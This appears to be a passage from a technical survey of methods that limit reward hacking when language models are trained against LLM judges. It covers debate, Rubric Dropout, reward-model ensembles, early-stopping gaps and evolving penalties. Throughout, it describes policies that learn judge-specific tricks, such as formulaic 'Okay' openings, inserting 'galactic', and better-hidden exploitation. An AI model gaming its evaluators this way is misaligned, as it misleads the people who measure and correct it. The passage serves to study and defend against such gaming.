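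Debate training made the judge about four percentage points more accurate, although no reward depended on the correct answer. Consultancy training did not measurably change the judge's accuracy. The researchers then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Across training checkpoints, the debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants therefore seem to have learned habits that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the consultants' win rates varied less during training, which lowers a correlation.

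Most of the benefit came from showing the judge both sides. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with debaters who had. Debates with a single round, in which neither side could reply, were as accurate as those with two. These results only weakly support the idea behind a critic like Bob, whose task is to refute. But they may not carry over to mathematics. The judge in this experiment couldn't read the story, so new quotations may have helped it more than rebuttals did, whereas a judge of mathematics has the whole problem and lacks only the ability to find the error.

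### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

If the judge always scores a given criterion, a trick that satisfies it reliably earns reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward unreliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The method differs from ordinary rubric training in four ways.

1. For each prompt, choose a random fraction f of the criteria to leave out, but keep at least three.
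2. Score every answer in the group on the same remaining criteria.
3. Use the weighted share of those criteria that the answer meets as its reward.
4. Choose again at the next step, and use the full rubric for all evaluations.

GRPO compares the answers to a prompt with each other, so their rewards have to use the same criteria. Otherwise, two identical answers could get different rewards. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

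Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and if each criterion drops out independently, an answer's advantage has

average = (1 − f) × advantage under the full rubric

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of squared contributions from the individual criteria

Dropout makes the reward noisier for an answer whose lead comes from one criterion than for an answer whose lead is spread across several. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points under the full rubric, one by 4 on a single criterion and the other by 1 on each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second.

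It does not make that answer less rewarding on average, though, and random noise mostly slows learning instead of changing what the policy learns. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an intuition, not as an explanation of their results. Dropout also does not protect against a trick that gets the judge to accept every criterion, since an answer using it gets full marks on any part of the rubric.

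### What Rubric Dropout achieved

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on prompts from two other datasets, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, both graded the answers. Without dropout, the medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

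The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, in percent. The last column is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and Claude rejected.

| Tasks | Criteria left out | Claude's score, peak | Claude's score, steps 400–600 | Accepted only by the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
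| Medical | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. On science prompts, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Dropout hardly changed the score on the training prompts, so it caused little loss in the reward used for training.

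Nearly every result comes from a single run, and the one experiment that was repeated gave inconsistent results. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy twice on medical prompts with half the criteria left out. One run averaged 26.2 over the late steps and the other 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2, so the first run's three-point benefit did not appear in the second. The medical gains in the table are smaller than the difference between the two dropout runs, so they could be chance. The science gains of six to seven points are harder to attribute to chance.

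Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so if one copy is left out, another can still reward the trick. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested "block dropout", which groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The largest gain, again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

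### Combining several reward models

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models in place of one. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

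Suppose four models give an answer a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2, the lowest score is −2, and with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. If the first four models are wrong, using the lowest score or the penalised score avoids most of the error. But if all five models overrate the answer at 3, every rule gives 3.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the penalised score both prevented over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The mean didn't prevent it when those labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the same two scores reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

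The five models had the same architecture, pretraining and preference data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Averaging the models could therefore reduce errors that varied with the seed, but not a bias in the shared data, such as a preference for long answers.

Later evidence suggests that more varied judges also share many errors. In Zhou's experiment, requiring agreement from three model families still let through more than half of the wrong answers. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the similar mistakes of their weak and strong graders to the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than to one model's blind spots. This evidence is indirect, because two graders can make the same kind of mistake on different answers. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues consider it hard, if not impossible, to avoid exploitation with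 reward models alone, even in combination (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

### Stopping before quality falls

Stopping at the right step would avoid most of the damage, but the training judge's score doesn't show when that is. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, that score was still at or near its highest value at the last checkpoint. They propose the **self-internalization gap**, a measure that needs no judge and compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

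For each of 300 evaluation prompts, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers. They then calculated how probable the same policy would find each answer with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If an answer's average log-probability is −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A typical token is about two thirds as likely without the rubric, since e^(−0.4) is 0.67. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the answers it would write with it. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

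Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise early in training will correlate strongly anyway, so comparing when they peak is a better test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader on medical prompts, both peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score for the 32-billion-parameter policy.

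For these three policies, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score within 0.13% of the best, while stopping at the peak of the training grader's score gave one between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. The method found a good stopping point, but its advantage on this measure was small.

The gap is useful only if there is a written rubric and the policy already writes good answers when given that rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies did so. With the rubric in its instructions, even the untrained model scored higher with the panel than any trained policy did without the rubric.

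Developers also can't use the gap to detect faults in the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued. Yet judges who ignored the rubric rated the resulting medical policy's answers worse than the original model's.

### Changing the judge during training

If the policy learns a fixed judge's flaws, a natural response is to fix them as they appear. Baldo and colleagues do this by adding penalties to a frozen reward model:

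reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the answer triggers

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores and looks for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, and a smaller model checks every later answer for the penalised behaviour. A penalty expires when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

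The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling conversations and, separately, on short stories. They used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

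With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties raised the best scores and more than halved the later decline. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had found did not prevent exploitation, and the penalties still improved the results.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise the criteria, the scoring method and the way the scores combine every five steps. Before adopting a revision, the system rescores the same recent answers with the old and new versions. It adopts a new version only if that version corrects the suspected fault, leaves the scores of sound answers alone and still separates better answers from worse ones. Three different judges rated the resulting policies the best of those compared in writing and roleplay.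 The rival methods used the same training data and the same model for scoring, so the advantage probably comes from how the system built its rewards.

Li and colleagues also give a reason to update a judge even when the policy hasn't exploited it. Late in training, most answers may earn nearly the same high score, which leaves GRPO with little training signal. A revised scoring method can give those answers different scores again.

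If the judge changes during training, scores from different steps are no longer comparable. For example, if Baldo and colleagues' method adds a penalty that 60% of answers trigger, the average reward drops by 0.3 at once, although the policy hasn't changed. A developer therefore needs at least one fixed evaluation to see whether the policy is improving.

Updates can also come too late. GRPO rewards an answer only relative to the others in its group, so a penalty that every answer triggers cancels out. If 99% of stories contain "galactic", every story will contain it in about 85% of 16-story groups, and the penalty will have no effect in those groups. Another problem is that penalties for persistent habits never expire, and the list tends to grow.

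The most serious risk is that the updates depend on another model detecting the flaw. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an updated judge can settle on a better-hidden form of exploitation. It also cites work in which a model that generated its own rewards still needed human preference data to become a reliable judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating a reward model, because the critic improves along with the policy. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same task. Kenton and colleagues also had to set a word limit to stop their critic from exploiting the judge.

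### A measurement routine for a training run

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without checking the results. The following routine adds a second judge and labelled answers to the earlier procedure for measuring a train-validation gap.

1. Before training, choose a second judge from a different model family, and use it only for measurement.
2. Score the starting policy with both judges, and check a random sample of its answers against reference answers or human labels.
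3. Every 20 to 25 steps, have both judges score new answers to the training and held-out prompts. Also track answer length and the most common openings and phrases.
4. Label a new random sample at fixed points in the run, and whenever the two judges' scores begin to diverge. Label some extra answers that both judges accept, since only labels can reveal errors that the judges share.
5. Choose the checkpoint by labelled accuracy on the validation prompts if there are enough labels, and otherwise by the second judge's score. Use new labels for the final measurement on the test prompts.

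| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge on training and held-out prompts | Memorised answers and judge errors limited to particular prompts | Tricks that also work on new prompts |
| Second judge on the same held-out answers | Errors that only the training judge makes | Errors that both judges make, and faults in a rubric they share |
| Reference answers | Wrong final answers that the judges accept | Bad reasoning that leads to a right answer |
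| Human labels | Faults that no rubric mentions | Rare tricks, and errors that also convince people |
| Length, openings and common phrases | A habit spreading through the answers | Fluent, varied answers that are wrong |

Labels are expensive, but the second judge can make an estimate from a small number of them more precise. Suppose it accepts 70% of 2,000 held-out answers. On 200 other answers from the same policy, it accepts 68%, but only 60% are correct according to the labels, so it overestimates accuracy by eight points. Subtracting this from 70% gives an estimate of 62%. If the judge and the labels disagree on 12% of the 200 answers, the standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 labels alone, and matching it without the judge would take nearly 360 labels.

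This correction, like the earlier one based on a judge's error rates, applies only to the checkpoint that produced the labelled answers. It has to exclude the extra labels from step 4, because they come only from answers that both judges accepted.

A developer who repeatedly picks checkpoints, settings or prompts by the second judge's score will gradually fit the policy to that judge too. Agreement between the judges then becomes weaker evidence, and the developer needs new labels or another unused judge for the final test.
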